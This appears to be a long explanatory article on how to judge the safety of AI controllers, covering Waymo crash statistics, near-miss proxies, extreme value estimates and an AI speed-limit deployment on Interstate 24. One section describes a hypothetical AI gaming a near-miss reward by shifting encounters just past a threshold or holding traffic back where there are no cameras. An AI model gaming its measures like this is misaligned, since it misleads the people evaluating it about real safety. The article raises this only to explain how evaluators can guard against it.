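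So the argument depends on whether anyone can justify being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple backup system, separate from the machine learning, that monitors the car and stops it safely. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, then look at how many similar systems, verified the same way, proved free of dangerous faults over years of use. Failure-free simulation could add to their confidence.

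This is reasonable for a machine with a well-defined safe state. A cooling plant, for example, can return to its old programmed rules, which have run for years. It is harder for a car, because a backup that can stop safely is useless if it doesn't detect a pedestrian, and stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. A new technology also lacks similar systems with long records to use as evidence.

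The method also applies to the 42-day trial. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the AI has no more than one accident per century at the site. They would need about nine accident-free months to be 95% sure that it has less than one a year, rather than the three years the ordinary bound requires. But 21 accident-free days would raise their confidence only from 90% to 90.5%. If that was enough for them to adopt the AI, they had almost all of that confidence before the trial.

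### Software updates and new environments

Adding up months or miles assumes that the accident rate stayed the same throughout. A software update, a move to a new city or a different season can change it.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this problem. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and its engineers then install a new version. If they are certain the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million further miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed from the start.

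The last figure follows from what the engineers are assumed to know, though it looks paradoxical. They had a strong direct belief that the first version met its goal, but they only have a belief about how the second version compares with the first. The old miles can't show whether the update introduced a new fault, so new driving has to rule that out. If the engineers could directly justify the same 90% belief for the new version, they could start again and would need only 69 million miles.

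After a serious failure, the responsible course is to modify the system, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that a new test then has to begin. The fix therefore weakens the evidence that the system is safe, even though it probably makes the system safer.

A fix can also fail. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled its software in December 2025 after its vehicles had driven past stopped school buses that were flashing their red lights. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most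 of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software.

The update may still have made a difference despite those incidents, because Waymo was also driving much more. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage in four cities at 170.7 million miles through December 2025. By June 2026, the total for those cities had reached about 263 million. With that increase, incidents could rise even if the rate fell. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so this hazard would not have shown up in a count of crashes.

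### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo's safety comparison draws on far more exposure than any six-week trial can provide. By June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board. Over that distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's vehicles had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the benchmark rate, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected.

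The difference varies a great deal between types of crash:

| Type of crash with any injury | Expected from human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total, and they have by far the smallest reduction of the types listed. In most of the serious ones, another driver probably hit the driverless vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzed federal crash reports from several operators of automated driving systems (ADS). In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless vehicles might help cause some of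 these crashes by braking abruptly, although Jang found no sign of this. Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they already include any such effect.

The benchmark is the average human driver in the counties where Waymo operates, including drunk and distracted drivers. It comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights it toward the areas where its own vehicles drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

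Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Newer cars are also safer than old ones, but the age of the cars is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its vehicles had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models.

Independent researchers have reached a similar overall conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared driverless vehicles with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and the formula for comparing two counts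 gives an interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, so a good record in one city doesn't reliably predict the size of the benefit in another. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, far too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse.

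Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, and shows both as a 100% reduction. Over 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, the zero-accident upper limit is about 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22, so the result is consistent with Waymo being no safer than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries.

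One criticism of the injury figures is that driverless taxis are often empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless vehicle had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in severity. But this can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes were reduced by as much as injury crashes.

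The companies also write the crash reports that researchers may use to assess how serious a crash was. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions in these reports whether a crash would normally be reported to the police. It classed 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag as not reportable, because the description never mentioned the airbag. In the same federal data, driverless vehicles were towed far more often than the vehicles they collided with, apparently because operators tow any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The reports can therefore make driverless crashes look milder or more serious than they were, depending on which criterion researchers use.

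Even so, the evidence on injury crashes is strong. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for its errors alone to explain an 82% reduction. The result applies only to Waymo, since no other operator publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and only to surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. It also covers the whole service, including remote staff who advise the vehicles in unusual situations. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes for each, so the figures don't show how safe the current version is.

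Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate used in the RAND report, human driving over that distance would result in about three deaths. Waymo therefore doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

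## Measuring near misses and other proxies for accidents

The 42-day trial will probably record no accidents, so its organizers may count a more frequent event and treat it as a sign of danger. Statisticians call such an event a proxy or surrogate outcome. For example, *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of driving in Milan, used 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking or acceleration from six weeks of data.

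Suppose the site has 20 near misses a day, so each side of the trial records about 420. That is more than the roughly 370 per side needed to rule out a 20% increase, although the number needed in practice is somewhat higher because near misses cluster on bad days. Whether the result also holds for accidents depends on how accidents are related to near misses.

There is no standard ratio of near misses to accidents. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) reports 3,374 near-crashes and one crash in a 30-day driving test. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) reports 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from the 100-Car study, which followed drivers around Washington for two years. Much of the difference in ratio probably comes from what each team counted as a near-crash.

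### The main measures

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one vehicle following another, it is

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}}-v_{\text{leader}}}$$

Suppose a car traveling at 30 meters per second is 24 meters behind a truck traveling at 18. The car is closing at 12 meters per second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. If the driver doesn't brake until the gap is 15 meters, the TTC falls to 1.25 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold, so this would usually count as a near miss.

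The time-to-collision (TTC) formula applies only when the follower is faster. A driver five meters behind a truck at the same speed has no TTC, although the driver would have almost no time to react if the truck braked. The formula also assumes that both vehicles are moving along one line. At intersections, analysts use a two-dimensional version that predicts when the outlines of the two vehicles would overlap. They can also use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict.

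Other proxies need less detailed tracking, or none:

| Proxy | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | A vehicle slows faster than a set rate | A distracted driver may crash without braking |
| Speed difference | Neighboring vehicles, or successive stretches of road, have very different speeds | The difference may be harmless if the vehicles are far apart |
| Breached operating limit | A temperature, pressure or separation leaves its permitted range | The count depends on where engineers set the limit |
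| Override | A person or a fixed rule replaces the AI's action | The count depends on how closely staff watch and how far they trust the AI |
| Disengagement | A self-driving system hands control to the human driver, or the driver takes it | The count depends on the driver in the same way |

The Nashville researchers reported the accuracy of an AI's warnings. This is an even less direct proxy for accidents, because a correct warning helps only if drivers respond to it.

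Tracking errors can also distort counts of near misses. Salah and colleagues note that tracking software is most likely to lose a vehicle, or confuse it with another, where road users are negotiating who goes first. In an A/B test, errors that affect both controllers equally should mostly cancel out. But if the AI makes vehicles travel in tighter groups, the vehicles may hide each other from the sensors, and recorded near misses could fall without any change in safety.

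### What makes a proxy valid

To support a safety claim, a proxy has to predict accidents. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard-braking data from cars using Google's navigation software with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. After adjusting for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps, they found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states.

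However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. On the usual interpretation, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. Evidence that an AI had halved hard braking would therefore not show that it had halved crashes in either state. Where drivers brake may also matter. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic signals, where rear-end crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

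Even if a proxy predicts accidents, it can show an AI's effect on them only if the AI affects accidents by changing the proxy. Comparing roads cannot establish this. Li and colleagues describe a California freeway where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are only about 100 meters apart. Hard braking there is more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways, and there were over 80 crashes in ten years. The layout of the ramps probably causes both. An AI that smoothed the approaching traffic might reduce the braking, but it would not change the layout, and we cannot tell from the data how many crashes would remain.

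Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Tumor disappearance by the time of surgery was a good predictor of which patients would do well. Those whose tumors had disappeared went on to have less than half the rate of relapse and similar events of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But tumor disappearance was almost useless for predicting which treatments would help. Across 12 randomized trials with nearly 12,000 patients, a treatment's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events.

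The equivalent test for AI controllers would need about a dozen trials, each large enough to measure the effect on both near misses and accidents. Even then, the relationship might not hold for a new controller. In advanced colorectal cancer, one proxy explained 98% of the variation in an early set of trials but 46% in a later set, after doctors had gained more treatments to use once the disease progressed.

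### Fewer near misses, more accidents

Suppose hard braking on a highway is common in stop-and-go traffic, where one episode in 20,000 ends in an accident, and rarer at high speed, where one in 1,000 does. The AI halves hard braking in stop-and-go traffic but doubles it at high speed, perhaps because the speed limits it sets clear queues sooner but change too abruptly when traffic is moving fast.

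| Per year | Human operators | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in stop-and-go traffic | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Hard braking at high speed | 600 | 1,200 |
| Total hard braking | 8,600 | 5,200 |
| Expected accidents | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In this example, the AI reduces hard braking by 40% but increases accidents by 40%. The 42-day trial would record about 300 episodes of hard braking on the AI's days and about 500 on the operators', which would look like strong evidence that the AI is safer. There would also be a 92% chance of no accident on the AI's days. Every accident in the example begins with hard braking, so the AI does affect accidents through the proxy, but the total count treats all episodes as equally dangerous. Counting hard braking at high speed separately would reveal the problem, with about 70 episodes under the AI and 35 under the operators.

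Something similar has happened in medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, and later trials found it significantly increased cardiac deaths. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give a numerical example of this in which the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm. The drug greatly improves rhythm in patients who would probably survive anyway, but worsens it in patients whose survival depends on their rhythm.

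*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a proxy might mislead in this way. They translate easily to the highway:

- Could the AI cause accidents by a route that bypasses the proxy? Smoother traffic might make drivers less attentive, and an inattentive driver may hit the car in front without braking at all.
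- Could something else, such as the layout of a junction, cause both the near misses and the accidents?
- Could the AI reduce near misses in one situation while accidents come mostly from another, as in the table?

Answering "probably not" to all three questions is reassuring, but those answers are judgments rather than measurements. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. In this case, one condition is that accidents must be no more likely under the AI than under the operators at the same level of near misses. Nobody can check that without accident data from the AI, and the proxy was used because those data were lacking.

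### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate an accident rate from near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For road traffic, analysts record the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter, measure how quickly encounters become rarer as the lowest TTC gets shorter, and extend that pattern to a TTC of zero, which is a collision.

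They first choose a threshold, *u*, and keep only the encounters below it. If the threshold is too loose, ordinary driving determines the shape of the curve. If it is too strict, too few encounters remain to estimate the curve at all. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a distribution, which has a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ*. The probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a collision is

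$$p=\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose the AI's 21 days produce 420 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the best fit has *σ* = 0.36 and *ξ* = −0.2. Then *p* is about 0.00013, or one in 7,800. Multiplying *p* by 420 and scaling up from 21 days to 365 gives 0.9 collisions a year.

This estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter, *ξ*. If *ξ* were −0.1 and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 33 collisions a year. If *ξ* were −0.25, it would be zero, because the fitted curve would end before it reached a collision. With 420 encounters, the usual formulas give a 95% interval of roughly zero to 10 collisions a year. This is much narrower than the range of zero to 52 a year from 21 accident-free days, but it is still too wide to distinguish an AI as safe as the operators from one several times as dangerous.

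The interval also assumes that the curve continues smoothly to zero. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states the underlying assumption that near misses and collisions lie on one spectrum, with collisions at the extreme end. This is plausible for drivers who brake a little too late, but less so for a driver who has fallen asleep, whose crash may not fit the pattern of near misses among drivers who were awake. When the method compares two controllers, some errors may cancel out, but only if the tail has the same shape for the AI as for the human operator.

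### Comparing the estimates with real crashes

Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, applied the theory to 11 hours of video from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. They used post-encroachment time between vehicles in the same lane and compared their estimates with three years of rear-end crashes. Their method estimates the threshold together with the rest of the model, while the two established methods choose it first, one by inspecting graphs and the other by a regression on traffic conditions. The table gives crashes per year, with 95% intervals for the estimates.

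| Intersection | Observed | Their best model | Threshold from graphs | Threshold from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Ave and 128 St | 4.7 | 5.3 (0–52) | 24 (0.5–390) | 44 (10–174) |
| 72 Ave and 132 St | 0.3 | 0.0 (0–2) | 0.2 (0–257) | 6.5 (0–67) |
| Fraser Hwy and 168 St | 3.3 | 3.5 (0–38) | 357 (25–1,268) | 199 (47–648) |

The best model's central estimates are very close to the crash records, but its intervals are very wide. At Fraser Highway, the choice of threshold method changed the estimate by a factor of 100. Yue and colleagues also tried four other versions of their model, whose estimates for that intersection ranged from 3.7 to 131. The version they chose had the best statistical fit as well as the closest estimates, so the choice was not arbitrary. But someone without crash records to check it against would have had much less reason to trust it.

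Analysts usually have only a few hours to a few days of video, according to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023). A six-week trial with permanent cameras would provide far more, which would narrow the intervals but wouldn't by itself settle which model to use.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested whether simulated near misses can predict real crashes. The researchers used two simulators to model the morning peak at five intersections in Leeds, UK, running each simulated hour five times. One simulator moved vehicles by fixed rules, and the other used a model that its developers had trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. The researchers measured time to collision (TTC) in two dimensions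 and used extreme value theory to estimate crashes per year.

All five estimates from the learned simulator fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. At one intersection, the estimate was 4.25 crashes a year and the police had recorded 2.67. The rule-based simulator's estimates were either zero or statistically invalid. The learned simulator's results are encouraging because the method used no crash data and was not calibrated to the sites. But the police had recorded so few crashes that the intervals were wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every site would also have fallen within all five.

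The estimates also depended on how the researchers combined the runs. The five estimates fell within the intervals when the researchers fitted a curve to each run and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the runs and fitted a single curve. At one intersection, pooling lowered the estimate from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01 for the same simulated traffic.

Counting the learned simulator's own crashes gave much worse results. The simulator produced no crashes at three intersections and the equivalent of 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year at the other two, where the real figures were 0.67 and 2.67. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. An AI controller trained in simulation could therefore learn to prevent the simulator's crashes without learning anything about real ones.

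### Disengagements and overrides

Companies that test self-driving cars with a human driver on board often report disengagements per mile, a figure that tends to fall over time. Zhao and colleagues fitted trends to 51 months of this data from Waymo and found the forecasts useful for planning further tests, but they argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car, are an imperfect measure of safety partly because they depend on the driver. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed because they cause no harm. Drivers also trust the car more and watch it less as it improves. Suppose that a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a year of testing and its drivers catch 99. The next year it makes 60, and its less attentive drivers catch 55. Disengagements have fallen by 44%, but uncaught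 mistakes have risen from one to five.

The other reason is that a falling trend doesn't mean every software update is an improvement. The latest version is the one that matters, and it may be worse than the one before. A forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect this until the new version starts to fail. To rely on the trend, engineers would need separate evidence that each update makes dangerous failures less likely, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet provide it.

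The same arguments apply to staff overrides in the 42-day trial. Overrides triggered by fixed rules are more consistent, because staff can tire or come to trust the AI. But the number of rule-based overrides falls if engineers loosen the limits during the trial, as the DeepMind and Trane team did with some limits, so a count is meaningful only alongside a record of the limits in force.

### Training an AI on the proxy

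Salah and colleagues describe how engineers can build near-miss measures into a controller, as a quantity to minimize or a limit to stay within. This is reasonable, since accidents are too rare for an AI to learn much from them. But it makes the near-miss count weaker evidence of safety, because the training rewards any action that lowers the count, whether or not that action prevents accidents.

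Suppose an AI loses a point for every encounter with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds. It gains as much by raising the TTC of an encounter from 1.45 seconds to 1.55, which hardly changes the danger, as by preventing an encounter at 0.3 seconds. If the first is easier, the AI will mostly learn to do that. It could also lower the count by holding traffic back on a stretch of road without cameras, or by replacing rear-end conflicts with crossing conflicts that the TTC formula doesn't cover. The AI could do all of this without any intent to deceive, just by maximizing its reward.

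Extreme value theory may not correct for this. If encounters pile up just above 1.5 seconds, the tail below that point no longer has the smooth shape the method assumes, and an estimate based on that tail could be much too high or much too low.

A milder form of the problem arises when engineers design a controller to improve almost exactly what the proxy measures. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track, in which the researchers controlled the speed of one car. That car drove steadily at the average speed, which removed the stop-and-go waves the human drivers had created. The researchers compared braking events, among other outcomes, in runs of 7 to 10 minutes. A controller that smooths traffic should reduce braking almost by definition, so fewer braking events would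 confirm that it works as designed but add little evidence about crashes.

Organizers can reduce this risk by judging the AI on measures that weren't used in its training. If the engineers trained it on TTC, the organizers could measure hard braking, broken down by speed, and ask reviewers who don't know which controller was in charge to rate video of the worst encounters. They can also plot the whole distribution of TTC instead of counting events below one threshold, which would reveal a cluster of encounters just above the threshold, at 1.55 seconds for example. If engineers later retune the AI to improve its scores on the new measures, the organizers will need different ones for the next trial.

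## AI-set speed limits on a Nashville highway

In March 2024, an AI controller began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 (I-24) between Nashville and Murfreesboro, a highway that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Researchers have published both proxies for safety, such as the accuracy of warnings, and crash counts. The AI did clearly better on the proxies than the fixed rules that previously controlled the speed-limit signs. The crash counts are harder to interpret, mainly because the signs had already been running for almost nine months when the AI took over.

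### How the controller works

The limits appear on 67 overhead signs about half a mile apart, and each sign shows a single limit for all lanes. Roadside radar reports traffic speeds every 30 seconds, and the AI updates the signs just as often.

Zhang and colleagues treated each sign as a separate learner, but all the signs share one policy, the learned rule for turning measurements into a speed limit. The policy takes in the speed and density of traffic near the sign and near the next sign upstream, plus the limit just set for the next sign downstream, and selects 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It sets the limits in order, starting at the downstream end, so that each sign can prepare drivers for the limit ahead. The training reward did not include crashes; it penalized high limits in congestion and favored stepping limits down gradually before a queue and showing high limits when traffic was flowing.

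The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight signs and one busy on-ramp that caused a queue. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the limits. They then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the 17 westbound miles. From January 1, 2024, they ran it in shadow mode, in which it computed limits from live data but did not post them. On March 8, it began controlling the signs.

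### How often fixed rules replace the AI's choice

Four fixed rules restrict the speed limits shown to drivers. The limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. It must stay close to the actual speed of traffic and below the local maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches. No sign may show a higher limit than both of its neighbors.

The abstract gives the share of decisions that stood unaltered as "up to 98%". That figure covers the whole day and leaves out the signs with a lower maximum. The full results, from 34 million decisions over six months, vary more:

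| Signs | Whole day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Westbound, without the lower-maximum signs | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Eastbound, without the lower-maximum signs | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Most of the gap between the rows comes from signs with a maximum below 70 mph, and the overrides on those signs are harmless. The researchers trained the policy as if every sign could show 70 mph, so on an empty road a rule has to lower the policy's choice on these signs all day.

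The peak-hour column is more informative because at night the right limit is nearly always the maximum, so a high score is easy. In the eastbound peak, fixed rules replaced more than one in eight of the AI's choices, even excluding the signs with a lower maximum, mostly because the AI's limit was too far from the actual speed of traffic. The percentages also don't show how often the AI would have broken the 10 mph rule on its own, because the software removes the options that rule forbids before the AI chooses.

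The controller also changed over time. The team had put out 16 releases of the surrounding software by December 2024, some of which refined the AI. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that when a sign's speed limit was higher than those of both neighboring signs, it dropped to the lower of their two limits, while the 2025 paper says it dropped to the higher. Unless one of these is a misprint, drivers have seen at least two versions of that rule.

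### Response to unusual congestion

To measure how quickly the AI reacts, Zhang and colleagues went through plots of radar speeds from January 1 to June 20, 2024, and marked 546 episodes of congestion that did not fit the daily pattern, such as a queue behind a crash. On average, the AI responded less than one minute after the congestion began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rules. On a roadway that carries 6,000 vehicles an hour in one direction, about 100 more vehicles get a warning for each minute saved.

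This comparison is fairly sound. Only one controller ran the signs at any time, so the other's response was hypothetical, but a new speed limit can hardly change traffic within the first minute or two. The researchers also used the latest version of the older rules, which engineers had already updated to respond faster. One limitation is that timing starts when the radar shows slow traffic, which may be some time after the crash that caused it.

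The comparison with people is much weaker. For 337 of the episodes, the traffic management center had a record, which appeared more than nine minutes after the congestion began. This delay doesn't show how long people take to notice a crash, because an operator might see one on camera and send a patrol truck before logging it. Some staff have also begun to check the nearest camera when a sign lowers its limit at an odd time or place, so part of the human record already depends on the signs.

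### Warnings of slow traffic

A sign gives a correct warning if it shows 30 mph, the lowest limit, when a driver passing it will have to slow below 30 before reaching the next sign. It gives a false warning if it shows 30 and the driver never has to slow to 40. Zhang and colleagues tested both controllers on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using seven westbound signs on a stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They reconstructed traffic speeds from the camera data and simulated cars driving through that traffic.

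| Controller | Data used to set the limit | Data used to score it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| AI | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| AI | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The AI missed 11.4% of the slowdowns and the older rules missed 25.6%, so the AI cut missed warnings by more than half without giving more false ones. The "14% improvement" in the abstract is a difference of 14 percentage points. The results for both controllers come from the same 15 mornings, so bad weather can't explain the gap. But the 50,400 log entries for each controller cover only those 15 mornings, so a proper confidence interval would need the results for each morning.

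The third row shows the AI's score when its own radar averages determine what counts as a slowdown. Those averages hide short slowdowns, so the score omits the ones the AI missed, which only the independent cameras revealed. The fourth row suggests that better sensors would improve the AI's warnings by about another five points.

The older rules ran in shadow mode during this test, so the researchers scored them on traffic that the AI was managing. If the AI's limits changed how queues formed, the older rules might have scored better or worse had they been setting the limits. The measure is also close to what the AI learned to do, since its reward penalized high limits in congestion. The result is still good evidence that the AI gives better warnings than the older rules did.

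### The crash result

The signs began showing variable limits on June 20, 2023, under the older rules. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before that date with the year after. They counted the system as active whenever the nearest sign showed a reduced limit. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the software to work out when the sign would have shown one.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
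|---|---|---|---|
| System active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A secondary crash is one that results from an earlier crash, for example when a driver runs into the back of the queue.

The AI ran the signs for only 104 of the 366 days in the second year. The researchers state that they pooled data from the older rules and the AI to get a larger sample, but others don't separate the two. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14% reduction. Gigax's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* lists the reduction among the achievements of the AI's first year.

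The 14% drop could also be due to chance. Crashes fell from about 221 to about 190, and the formula for comparing two accident counts gives a 95% interval from 29% fewer crashes to 4% more.

The case is stronger if we compare against crashes with the system inactive. Those rose by 12%, perhaps because traffic grew by 6.6%, and crashes with the system active might also have risen without the signs. The abstract reports a 26% reduction, which is the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. Dividing the crash ratio for active periods by the ratio for inactive periods is more accurate and gives a reduction of about 24%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

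But this calculation requires the researchers to have sorted every crash correctly, and the total barely changed. Suppose the signs had no effect on safety, and about 30 of the second year's 500 or so crashes were counted as inactive when the first year's method would have counted them as active. That alone would produce almost exactly the fall and the rise in the table. It could happen if the real signs lowered their limits a little less readily than the reconstruction assumed. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the researchers did use a reconstruction for the first year and actual logs for the second. The rates are also per month, not per hour with the system active, so they don't account for any change in how long the signs showed reduced limits.

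Many crashes are missing from the data. The researchers counted only those that visibly disrupted traffic and also appeared in the traffic management center's database. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) compared databases with camera footage over about five months. The center's database contained 56% of the crashes on camera, the police-based one contained 45%, and 36% were in neither. These gaps could hide a benefit, because if the signs now alert staff to crashes they would once have missed, more crashes enter the center's database even when no more happen. The department found that the share of events that staff log had risen by 7%.

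Secondary crashes fell by half, from about 86 to 43. This drop is too large to be due to chance, with an uncertainty interval of 28% to 65% fewer crashes, but a later study found a much smaller change.

### Regression to the mean

A before-and-after comparison of crashes can mislead even if nothing else on the road changes. Suppose 100 stretches of highway are equally dangerous and average 10 crashes a year. By chance, some will have a bad year, and the worst ten will average about 16. If the agency puts new signs on those ten, they will probably average about 10 crashes the following year, a fall of more than a third, even if the signs do nothing. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any site chosen because of a recent bad record.

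Tennessee chose I-24 partly because it had one of the highest crash rates in the state. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, counted crashes there over eight years, each running from July to June:

| Year | All crashes | Secondary crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 1,594 | 120 |
| 2018–19 | 1,730 | 123 |
| 2019–20 | 1,821 | 308 |
| 2020–21 | 1,405 | 158 |
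| 2021–22 | 1,502 | 116 |
| 2022–23 | 1,468 | 97 |
| 2023–24 (signs running, AI from March) | 1,503 | 78 |
| 2024–25 (AI all year) | 1,543 | 96 |

The last year before the signs, 2022–23, had the fewest crashes of any year except 2020–21, during the pandemic, and the fewest secondary crashes of any year up to then. Regression to the mean would therefore have raised the later counts, so it does not explain the falls that Zhang and colleagues found and may even hide a benefit.

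The table's figures for secondary crashes are less encouraging. These crashes fell by 20% in the first year, not 50%, and were back at 96 in the AI's first full year. The two studies identified secondary crashes differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. The count fell from 213 in the two years before the change to 174 in the two years after. Gu and Han call this a 13.8% reduction, but it is 18.3%, with an interval from roughly zero to 33%.

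### Comparison with nearby highways

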